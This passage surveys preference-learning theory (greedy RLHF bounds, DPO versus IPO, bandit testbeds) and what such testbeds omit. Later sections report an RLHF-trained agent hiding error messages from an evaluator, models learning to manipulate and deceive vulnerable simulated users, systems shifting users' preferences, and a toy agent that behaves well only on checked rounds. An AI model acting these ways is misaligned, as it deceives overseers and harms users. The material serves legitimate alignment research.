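Computing a bonus for every possible response is difficult with large models. In October 2025, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that the agent can leave it out. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. It receives a prompt and samples one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy.
2. A rater compares the two.
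3. The agent refits its reward estimates to all the comparisons so far.
4. It reweights the reference policy by $e^{\eta \hat r}$, treating the estimates $\hat r$ as if they were correct.

Wu and colleagues call this greedy because the agent does not account for uncertainty. But it still samples its responses at random, unlike a greedy agent in an ordinary bandit.

The proof uses a limit on how far the policy can move. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, reweighting can't multiply or divide a response's probability by more than $e^{\eta}$. The probabilities that any two policies the agent might use give to the same response therefore differ by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta}$. This makes data from one policy informative about all the others, although possibly much less informative than about that policy itself. Zhao and colleagues avoid this factor because their bonus lets them measure errors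 under the agent's current policy.

The regret again grows as $\ln T$, but the constants are much larger. Wu and colleagues state their theorems with a factor of $e^{\eta}$, whereas the detailed proof for the Bradley-Terry model ends with

$$4\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, d\, \ln(NT/\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The constant $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 80 at $\eta = 1$ and 13,000 at $\eta = 3$. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential dependence on $\eta$ is necessary.

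They also prove logarithmic regret for preferences that don't come from rewards and so may contain cycles. The target is then a regularised form of Nash learning, in which two policies compete for the rater's preference and each is penalised for moving away from the reference. The constant in this proof grows roughly as $e^{9\eta}$, reaching about 130,000 at $\eta = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{14}$ at $\eta = 3$. Even with $d = 1$, the bound at $\eta = 1$ exceeds the largest possible loss until nearly two million rounds have passed.

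Wu and colleagues' simulations suggest that greedy sampling does far better than these bounds. The simulations used six fixed responses and random prompts, each described by five numbers, and each run was repeated five times. At $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling learned about as fast as agents with two different levels of optimism, but ended with slightly higher regret. It also converged at $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 3$. As Wu and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry setup, the simulated rewards would average about 3, although the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty was therefore weaker relative to the rewards than the values of $\eta$ suggest.

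### Finding only the best response

A logarithmic bound can still look slow given how quickly preference training seems to work. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that the bound measures more than many users need. An agent has no KL-regularised regret only if it gets the probability of every response right. But a developer may only want the learned reward model to rank the best response first, for example to pick the best of several drafts.

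Kang therefore scores the agent by temperature-zero regret. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its output, and at zero the model always picks the option it ranks highest. The agent loses reward only if the response it ranks first is worse than the true best. It still collects comparisons with its randomised policy, but those responses don't affect the score.

Kang proves that with this score, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the horizon. If the agent instead learns from a fixed set of comparisons of reference responses, its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The table compares the rates, omitting constants and other factors.

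| Analysis | What the agent must learn | Total regret | Samples for a loss of ε | Samples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | All the probabilities | $\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | All the probabilities | $\ln T$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | 100 |
| Wu and colleagues | All the probabilities | $\ln T$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | 100 |
| Kang | The best response | Bounded | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 5 |

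The result requires that, for every prompt, the best response beats every other response by at least some fixed margin. When the agent's errors are small enough relative to this margin, it ranks the best response first and loses nothing. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total expected loss is finite.

This assumption is demanding because it has to hold for every reward function the agent considers possible, not just the true one. A language model can often produce two paraphrases that are almost equally good. Kang replies that people can't reliably distinguish responses whose values are very close, and that the condition should apply to responses that differ meaningfully. Choosing the worse of two nearly tied responses also does little harm, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

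The bound can also be very loose. Consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. Raters prefer the better one 60% of the time, and the agent knows this but not which response is better. At $\eta = 1$, Kang's formula limits total regret to about 460,000. A direct calculation gives an expected regret of about 11, because the agent ranks the wrong response first in about 26 rounds and loses 0.41 each time.

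At $\eta = 10$, the limit rises to a trillion and the expected regret to about 150. The agent's policy then picks its favourite 98% of the time, so most pairs consist of the same response twice, and the rater's answer reveals nothing. (These figures are calculations from the model, not results in the paper.)

Kang's simulations reuse Wu and colleagues' setup with six responses. Kang ran 50 simulations of 200 rounds for each of three values of $\eta$, and the loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. To satisfy the margin condition, Kang searched random problems for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. The first 46 failed and the 47th had a smallest margin of 0.27, so margins that hold for every prompt were rare even in this small bandit. Kang acknowledges that the fitted model could represent rewards that are all equal, so the experiment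 didn't meet the theorem's full condition.

In a second experiment, the agent learned from up to 1,000 comparisons of reference responses. Exponential decay fitted the average loss better than decay proportional to $1/n$, with an $R^2$ of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. However, the exponential curve had two adjustable parameters, while the $1/n$ curve had only one.

If several responses are good enough, the learner only needs to find one of them. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study rewards that are either 0 or 1. At test time, the learner receives several responses to a new prompt from a reference policy and has to pick one with reward 1. If the policy gives such a response at least 20% of the time, about 23 responses are enough to include a good one with 99% probability.

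The harder part is learning to recognise a good response. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is possible with finite data exactly when what they call the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners, with one good and one bad response in each pair. If it is infinite, labels on some pairs may give no information about which response is good in others.

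### Why exploration takes care of itself

These results seem to conflict with the bandit alignment problem, where an agent has linear regret if it keeps exploring at a fixed rate. The greedy agents here do keep exploring. Suppose all estimated rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. Reweighting multiplies a response's reference probability by at least $e^{-\eta B}$, and rescaling divides it by at most $e^{\eta B}$. The response therefore keeps at least

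$$e^{-2\eta B}$$

times its reference probability, however bad the agent currently thinks it is.

This floor prevents the usual failure of greedy agents, because the agent keeps sampling even the responses it underestimates.

The results don't conflict because the two lines of research measure regret differently. In the three-response example, an agent that has learned everything and plays the best regularised policy at $\eta = 2$ has no further KL-regularised regret. By the ordinary criterion, it loses 0.325 per round compared with always giving C, or 325,000 over a million rounds. The floor that maintains exploration also makes this loss grow linearly, because the agent must keep giving A and B some of the time. KL-regularised regret excludes the loss because the comparison policy gives A and B just as often.

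These models also add no regret for requesting a comparison. The agent requests one in every round, so adding 0.1 per comparison would raise its regret by 100,000 over a million rounds. Wu and colleagues' agent also has lower regret because it is scored only on the first response in each pair. The second always comes from the reference policy, which falls short of the best regularised policy by 0.164 per round in the example. Counting that response would make regret grow linearly with the number of rounds, even under the KL-regularised criterion.

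So the results don't show that an agent can skip careful exploration when raters charge for their time or bad responses do harm during training. Weakening the penalty reduces the ordinary loss, but it also reduces exploration. In the example, raising $\eta$ from 2 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.325 to about 0.005 per round, while the probability of giving A falls from 18% to about 0.01%.

The floor is also relative to the reference policy. If the reference gives an excellent response once in a billion attempts and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with $\eta = 2$ can give it at most about seven times in a billion. The agent will then probably never learn how good the response is, but this adds little regret because the best regularised policy rarely gives it either.

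### When the penalty stops working

The floor disappears if the estimated rewards have no limit. This is the basis of a counterexample to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model. Since the best policy determines the differences between rewards, we can write them in terms of the policy:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

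where $\tau = 1/\eta$, so a larger $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. DPO substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and both methods find their exact optimum, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) considers two responses, one of which raters always prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can only produce a 100% preference if the difference in reward is infinite, so DPO's optimal policy never gives the less preferred response, whatever the value of $\tau$.

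This can happen even if raters sometimes disagree, because a small sample may not include any disagreement. If raters prefer the first response 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three comparisons will all favour it. The observed preference is then 100%, and the agent drops the second response completely.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a random one from the policy that produced the data. This can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. Suppose the data and the reference policy both contain the two responses equally often. The preferred response beats a copy of itself half the time and the other response always, for an average of 0.75. The other response averages 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so IPO gives the preferred response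 with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2\tau)}}$$

which is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$. The table applies the formulas for both methods to this case and to an observed preference of 80%.

| Penalty τ | DPO, 80% preference | DPO, 100% preference | IPO, 80% preference | IPO, 100% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
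| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

At $\tau = 10$, when the sample is missing a few disagreements, DPO's policy moves from 53.5% to 100%, but IPO's moves by only half a percentage point.

Although real preferences are noisy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that observed preferences are often exactly 0 or 1 in practice. They also point out that the number of possible prompts and responses is extremely large. With twenty comparisons of the same pair, an 80% preference would look unanimous only about 1% of the time, but few pairs are likely to have that many labels.

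A stronger reply is that developers stop training before the policy reaches DPO's exact optimum, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge as a remedy. They also suggest that standard RLHF is more robust than DPO because its reward models don't fit the data perfectly, which keeps the reward differences finite.

How much early stopping helps depends on the penalty. When two responses start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, DPO's loss determines how fast gradient descent in small steps lowers the rejected response's probability. At $\tau = 1$, reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 1%. At $\tau = 0.1$, it takes only 1.6 times as many. At $\tau = 10$, even reaching 1% would take about $10^{16}$ times as long as at $\tau = 1$. The penalty therefore affects how fast the probability falls but not its final value. The counterexample is most relevant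 to long training with a weak penalty.

Limiting the rewards also prevents the problem. In Kang's simulation, an online version of DPO with bounded reward parameters produced results indistinguishable from those of RLHF.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also compared DPO and IPO on small bandits. A later survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), summarises the result as evidence that DPO can overfit and that IPO can avoid overfitting.

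IPO has limitations too. Its reward is an average win rate, so without the penalty it favours the Borda winner, and its choice can depend on which weak responses are in the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO's loss depends only on the ratio of two responses' probabilities. If raters compare A and B but never C, a policy can move almost all its probability to C without changing the loss, as long as the probabilities of A and B shrink in proportion. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single optimum, but only if the data contain every response the reference policy can give.

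### When the data miss some responses

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (February 2026) uses a three-response bandit to show how poor data coverage can mislead DPO. The bandit has one empty prompt, and the responses have average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The second response, which is the best, is common in the data, while the other two are rare. Because the rare responses appear in so few comparisons, DPO may greatly overestimate one of them and train the model to give it.

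The experiment also tests χ²PO, a variant of DPO that more strongly penalizes responses that become much more likely than they were under the reference policy. χ²PO does better than DPO when the experimenters set the reference policy equal to the distribution that produced the data. If they don't know that distribution, χ²PO fails too, but the paper's own method, PEPO, still works.

Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed datasets is consistent with this failure, because the amount of data it requires grows with a coverage factor. To get this factor, divide how often the reference policy would produce each pair of responses by how often that pair appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If the reference policy gives a response a third of the time but the response fills only 1% of each position in the data, the ratio for a pair of such responses is about 1,100, and the theorem requires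 at least 1,100 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect coverage. Greedy learning can therefore need far more data when the agent can't collect its own.

An agent can fix poor coverage by generating new responses during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses a contextual bandit with Bradley-Terry preferences to analyse a version of DPO that collects each new batch of comparisons with its latest policy. As the policy improves, its comparisons become more informative. If each batch is large enough, the policy converges exponentially in the number of batches, while any method that uses only comparisons from the initial policy learns more slowly.

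The required batch size depends on coverage, so a poor starting policy requires larger batches. The paper also proposes choosing some comparisons for how much they reveal about preferences. This removes the dependence on coverage and guarantees convergence in two rounds.

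## Which features of real preference learning do bandit testbeds leave out?

Collecting fresh comparisons with every batch helps only if the raters' preferences haven't changed since the first batch. Researchers have built bandits for raters who disagree, teachers who lie and people who are still discovering their tastes, but these models all hold each person's underlying preferences fixed. They also leave out much of what makes a real system's mistakes serious.

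### Preferences that drift with exposure

In a standard bandit, the tenth pull of an arm is worth as much on average as the first. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on online workers who rated 50 comics from 1 to 9. The arms were five comic series. One group of 40 people read the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read the same comics but finished all ten from one series before starting the next.

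The group that read in rotation gave higher ratings to all five series. The difference was statistically significant for three of them, at 0.57, 0.45 and 0.29 points. Tiredness alone can't explain this, because both sessions were the same length and the average over all 50 comics still differed by 0.30. However, the confidence intervals may be too narrow, because Liu and colleagues resampled individual ratings, and ratings from the same reader tend to be similar.

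The average also combines groups with opposite preferences. Occasional comic readers preferred the rotation by 0.55 to 1.48 points, depending on the series, while daily readers preferred the blocks by 0.39 to 0.69. Each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people.

Drift undermines the usual definition of regret, which compares the agent with the best single arm. Suppose arm A is worth 0.8 after a break but only 0.5 if the agent also pulled it in the previous round, and arm B is always worth 0.6. Always pulling B earns 0.6 per round and has no regret by the usual definition, but alternating between the arms earns 0.7. Explore-then-exploit does worse than both. While it explores in rotation, it measures A at 0.8, so it commits to A and earns 0.5 from then on. (These numbers are illustrative.)

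In the comics study, the four bandit algorithms earned average totals of 308 to 324 points over 50 comics. The fixed rotation, which learns nothing about the reader, earned 317. With about 40 people per group, these differences are too small to rank the methods, but the similar scores suggest that variety may matter about as much as learning which series a reader likes.

Several existing bandits allow for drift. Liu and colleagues list versions in which an arm's reward depends on how often the agent has pulled it, or on how long ago the agent last pulled it. This is a modest extension, but the agent then has to plan, because each pull affects later rewards.

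Exposure seems to matter for chatbots too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than from personalisation. An experimenter who compared only the first and last days could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation.

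### Preferences that the system changes

Preference drift becomes more troubling when an agent can earn more reward by causing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of choices that change an agent's situation. In the extended model, the agent's actions can also change the person's reward function.

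In one example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob initially values seeing a conspiracy theory at −100 and doing nothing at 0. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100. If his preferences at each moment determine the reward, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps gives a total reward of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If his original preferences determine it, the total is −1,000.

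A bandit has only one reward function, so it can't represent a disagreement between what a person wanted before the agent influenced them and what they want afterward. An agent with low regret might have learned what the person originally wanted, or it might have changed them into someone who is easier to please.

It is simple to add changeable preferences to a bandit but hard to decide which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight objectives they examine. Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, so that the system resists a later change of mind. It can also make the person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

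Scoring by final preferences has the opposite problem, because it allows the system to do anything to a person who will approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A stricter objective requires that every version of the person prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option.

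We can't tell from the mathematics which change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise, for example, many people would favor the later Bob's preferences.

A longer horizon gives an agent more reason to influence a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for permanent preference changes when the agent earns the reward the person feels at each moment. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than any policy could earn without influence, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss.

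Some evidence suggests that training can produce such behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the results show that the training method can produce such strategies, but they don't show how often real users would reward them.

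Experiments with people have found smaller changes. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for such conversations in future. They made this choice right after the conversation, so the change may not last.

One response is to limit how much a system may change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the size of each shift and the total, both measured against what would have happened under a baseline policy. A bandit with changeable preferences could test such a rule, because the experimenter knows the preferences exactly. Outside a simulation, developers would have to estimate both the person's preferences and the ones she would have had under the baseline.

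### People who answer differently on another day

A person may answer the same question differently a few days later, even if their preferences haven't permanently changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people prefer chatbot responses that use information the chatbot has remembered about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the samples are too small to show that this difference is real.

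The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the overall figure. If a person picks the better response, A, 80% of the time and her answers are independent, her two answers will match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. But the same figure would result if she always picked A on 80% of days and always picked B on the other 20%.

The two explanations imply very different error rates for an agent that repeats its questions. If the answers are independent, the majority of eleven answers is wrong only about 1% of the time. If they depend on the day, the agent is wrong 20% of the time, however often it asks that day. Earlier results about how many questions to ask assume independence. A testbed could easily include a random effect for each day, and the agent would then have to learn to spread its questions over several days.

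Errors that consistently favor one option are harder to fix than random errors. Suppose people would choose A over B 55% of the time on reflection, but the wording of the question lowers this to 45%. Asking more questions with the same wording only makes the agent more certain that B is better.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for such patterns in two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale, comparing pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar content. In the first dataset, PRISM, 19.9% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such ratings probably don't reflect a preference at all, but a bandit agent would treat them as evidence of one.

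The figure for the second dataset, PluriHarms, is 35.7%, but it overstates the inconsistency because raters were judging how harmful prompts were, and four of the seven pairs of prompts did differ in harmfulness. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Less consistent raters judged the prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors are biased towards leniency, but they leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. However, the scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

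People can also be consistently drawn to things they don't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long she stays. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. If a tempting video holds her for 30 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10, she has to turn down the tempting video more than two-thirds of the time before the algorithm gets more of her time by showing the rewarding one.

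A user can steer a recommendation algorithm towards what is good for her by turning down tempting content. She loses whatever she would have enjoyed in it, so this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm steers her. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. In most bandit testbeds, by contrast, the person's feedback is noisy but still favours what is good for her.

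### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The teachers in the hidden utility bandit know exactly which items they are comparing, but someone judging an AI agent's work may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are illustrative. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try, so the evaluator values the empty log at −1.

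| Agent's choice | True average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors and loses 0.5 on every task, no matter how many comparisons it collects. Hiding errors would stop benefiting the agent only if the evaluator were at least 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

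Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. An evaluator that is too suspicious can cause the opposite failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to prove that it did well. In another of their examples, an agent fills the log with details the user doesn't want, because the evaluator would otherwise assume the agent had skipped the task. They prove that, when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal shows at least one of these failures, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose.

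A learner could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this on four toy cases in which ordinary RLHF led to the wrong policy. A learner that knew exactly what the evaluator believed found the right policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't always enough to work out her preferences, because her feedback may determine only an average value over the possible outcomes. In the software example, her answers show that an empty log is worth −1 to her. A hidden failure could be worth −5 and not trying 0, but values of +3 for a hidden failure and −2 for not trying fit her answers equally well. In the second case, the agent should hide its errors.

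This feature is among the easiest to restore. The software example is a three-armed bandit plus a rule for what the evaluator sees and believes after each pull. With a hidden utility bandit whose teachers saw only part of each item, researchers could study when an agent should give up reward for a fuller inspection.

### Actions with lasting consequences

A contextual bandit treats each prompt as unaffected by earlier responses, so the agent has no incentive to account for how a response affects later prompts. This can miss delayed harms such as those of clickbait, where users click right away but lose trust later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that is rewarded even when a system looks only one step ahead. They report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

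Suppose an honest recommendation earns 0.7 from a trusting reader and clickbait earns 1. After one piece of clickbait the reader becomes wary, and from then on clickbait earns 0.6 and an honest recommendation 0.4. Three honest recommendations in a row restore her trust. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

An agent that always recommends honestly earns 0.7 per round. A bandit agent that tries clickbait early finds that clickbait earns more than honesty, both at first and once the reader is wary. If it occasionally tests an honest recommendation on the wary reader, it gets 0.4 instead of clickbait's 0.6 and goes back to clickbait. Its measured regret is zero because clickbait is the better arm for a wary reader, but in the long run it earns 0.1 less per round than the honest agent. To do better, it would have to recommend honestly for three rounds, losing 0.2 in each, and then for six more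 to recover the loss.

In principle, researchers can turn any sequence of decisions into a bandit by treating each possible sequence as one arm. Twenty yes-or-no decisions would give about a million arms. The usual regret bound for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, of order $\sqrt{KT}$, is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $K$, so an agent that learned about each arm separately would need at least a million attempts. Assistance games model lasting consequences directly, but they are much harder to solve.

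### Generalisation and reward over-optimisation

Language models can learn preferences over far more than a million possible responses only because what they learn about one response carries over to others. In the bandit alignment problem, what the agent learns about one arm does not carry over to other arms. The hidden utility bandit allows some carryover because different arms can yield the same items. For example, if the arms are conferences and the items are papers, an agent that learns a student likes application papers can re-evaluate every conference.

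In both models, the agent keeps exact beliefs about the unknown quantities. Freedman and colleagues limit the set of possible utility functions to make this possible. This makes the experiments easier to interpret but leaves out a major problem of RLHF. A learned reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, and training a language model to score well can lead it to produce such responses. The score then rises while the true quality stalls or falls, which is known as reward over-optimisation.

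Suppose responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25. With 1,000 responses, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. Quality still rises with more responses, but half the apparent gain is error.

Now suppose that one response in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but gets a score of 10 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is one of these less than 2% of the time, so average quality is still about 1.2. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is one of these 63% of the time, so choosing from more responses lowers average quality to about −0.4.

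If an agent has exact beliefs and a correct prior, its estimate for the arm it picks is neither too high nor too low on average, because it has already lowered its estimates to account for its uncertainty. A testbed with such agents is therefore likely to understate the danger of relying on a learned reward.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives recent evidence that reward models can misjudge what people want in new situations. Each participant compared two responses to one of their own queries, one that used their stored memories and one that didn't. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When its instructions encouraged it to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

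Pretrained reward models predicted only 58.8% of the participants' clear preferences, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. They also favoured responses with memories much more often than the participants did. A chatbot trained to maximise these models' scores would probably use personal information more than people want, although the study didn't train one.

A new reward model, trained on other participants' judgements, predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences. People's inconsistency limits how accurate such a model can be. If the 74% retest rate for strong preferences reflects independent errors, even a model that always identified participants' underlying preferences would predict only about 85% of their answers.

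Some bandits do include generalisation. In the KL-regularised models, the agent fits a reward function across prompts and responses. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) extends this to many users who weigh the same features differently, so what the system learns from one user helps it serve others. Kang proves that greedy learning has bounded regret if users' tastes are varied enough to reveal every feature that could change which response is best.

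The proof requires that the learner can represent the true rewards and that every user's best response beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. It therefore doesn't cover over-optimisation caused by a reward model that can't represent what people want. The three-response bandit used to test direct preference optimisation is closer to the real problem, because a few misleading comparisons can make a rare response look best. Researchers could go further by giving the agent a reward model too simple to represent the true reward, then measuring how the true reward changes as the agent optimises harder.

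### Mistakes that no one can undo

In the bandit alignment problem, the worst possible pull loses 1 compared with the best, and the next round starts from the same state. Trying every arm is therefore safe, but exploring would be dangerous if one arm could end the game.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.9 in every round. Arm B gives 1, but each pull has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, after which both arms give 0 forever. In a bandit model, B would have an average reward of almost exactly 1 and be the best arm at every horizon. When the disaster's lasting effect is counted, B's expected total reward is higher than A's over 100,000 rounds (about 95,200 against 90,000) but lower over a million (about 632,000 against 900,000).

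The agent can't safely learn the risk of disaster from B by trial. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million, it would have to pull B about three million times without a disaster. If the risk is exactly one in a million, there is a 95% chance of a disaster during those pulls.

People can sometimes warn an agent about a bad outcome before it happens. In the hidden utility bandit, a teacher can compare items that the agent has never received, so the agent can learn that an item is terrible before any arm yields it. But the agent still has to pull the arms to find out which one yields that item. A useful extension would let the agent ask about the arms too, and would include a state it could never recover from.

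Even without permanent damage, average regret can hide rare harm. Suppose a chatbot serves 98% of users perfectly but loses one unit of reward with each of the other 2%. Its average regret is 0.02, which is lower than that of a chatbot that loses 0.03 with every user. This is a concern because Williams and Carroll trained models that learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of users.

Averaging is reasonable when losses are small and can offset one another, as with clicks on headlines. When they can't, experimenters could report the worst 1% of runs or require the agent to keep the chance of disaster below a limit. Either would be easy to add to a simulation, but most of the guarantees described so far are for expected regret and would not carry over.

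### Questions and rewards on one scale

Most of the testbeds with a query cost subtract it from the agent's reward, so someone has to decide how much reward a question is worth. Comparisons can't determine this amount, because they don't separate the size of the rewards from the teacher's reliability.

The fee for a comparison can be easy to measure. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned \$14 an hour for a session of about 30 minutes, with up to 15 comparisons each, so a comparison cost at least \$0.47. The dollar value of a slightly better chatbot response is much harder to measure. The developer also pays the fee, while users get the benefit.

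An error in this exchange rate changes how many questions the agent asks, but less than proportionally. Under the simplest stopping rule that Tucker and colleagues propose, the number of questions the agent pays to ask varies with the fee to the power −2/3, so setting the fee eight times too high would make the agent stop after a quarter as many questions. Even that could be far too few if the questions concern rare but severe harms.

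A fixed budget of questions avoids having to decide how much reward each question is worth, but someone still has to choose the budget. Reporting reward and the number of questions separately would let readers weigh the two themselves, but it would not give the agent a rule for when to ask. A testbed would therefore need to show results for a range of penalties per question.

### An agent with goals of its own

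Every failure described so far comes from a bad objective, missing information or a poor learning rule. The experimenter usually writes a bandit agent's decision rule directly, so an agent that uses Thompson sampling, for example, can't secretly prefer another arm or behave well only while someone is watching.

A language model's decision rule comes from training instead. Developers train a network until it behaves well on the training tasks, and the goals it learns may differ from the ones they intended. Lang and colleagues distinguish their results from deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which an AI system pretends to share people's goals while planning to take over later. The agent in their software example hides errors because doing so gets a good score from the evaluator, whereas a deceptively aligned system would seek a good score only as a means to another goal.

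The manipulative models in Williams and Carroll's experiments don't show deceptive alignment either. The training rewarded positive feedback, and the models learned to get it. Better feedback could in principle fix that, but a deceptively aligned system would give good answers even to a perfect evaluator, because it behaves well only to avoid correction.

A bandit can represent the consequences of such behaviour. Suppose people check 5% of rounds and the agent can tell which ones. It pulls the approved arm in those rounds and the arm it prefers in the rest, adding 0.2 regret each time. Its measured regret is zero, but its true regret averages 0.19 per round. Researchers could use this model to compare ways of checking, such as making the checks harder to recognise.

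The model could not show whether training produces agents like this, because the experimenter has put the hidden goal in by hand. Studying that question requires agents that learn their behaviour through training, and tests under conditions that differ from those in training. The neural-network robots in the assistive bandit are a small step towards this, since some of them made people worse off when paired with a kind of learner they had not trained with. But the robots' narrow training can explain this without supposing that they had goals of their own.

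The table shows where each feature appears among the models described so far.

| Feature | Model that includes it | Models that omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that drift with exposure | Bandits whose rewards depend on past pulls | Bandit alignment problem, hidden utility bandit, active bandit, assistive bandit |
| Preferences that the system can change | Dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues | All the bandit testbeds |
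| People whose impulses conflict with their interests | Engagement game of Shirali | Bandit alignment problem, hidden utility bandit, active bandit |
| Evaluators who see only part of what happened | RLHF model of Lang and colleagues | Bandit alignment problem, hidden utility bandit, dueling bandits |
| Actions with lasting consequences | Assistance games, dynamic-reward model | Standard and contextual bandits |
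| Generalisation between options | KL-regularised contextual bandits, shared-feature model of Kang, and partly the hidden utility bandit | Bandit alignment problem, active bandit |
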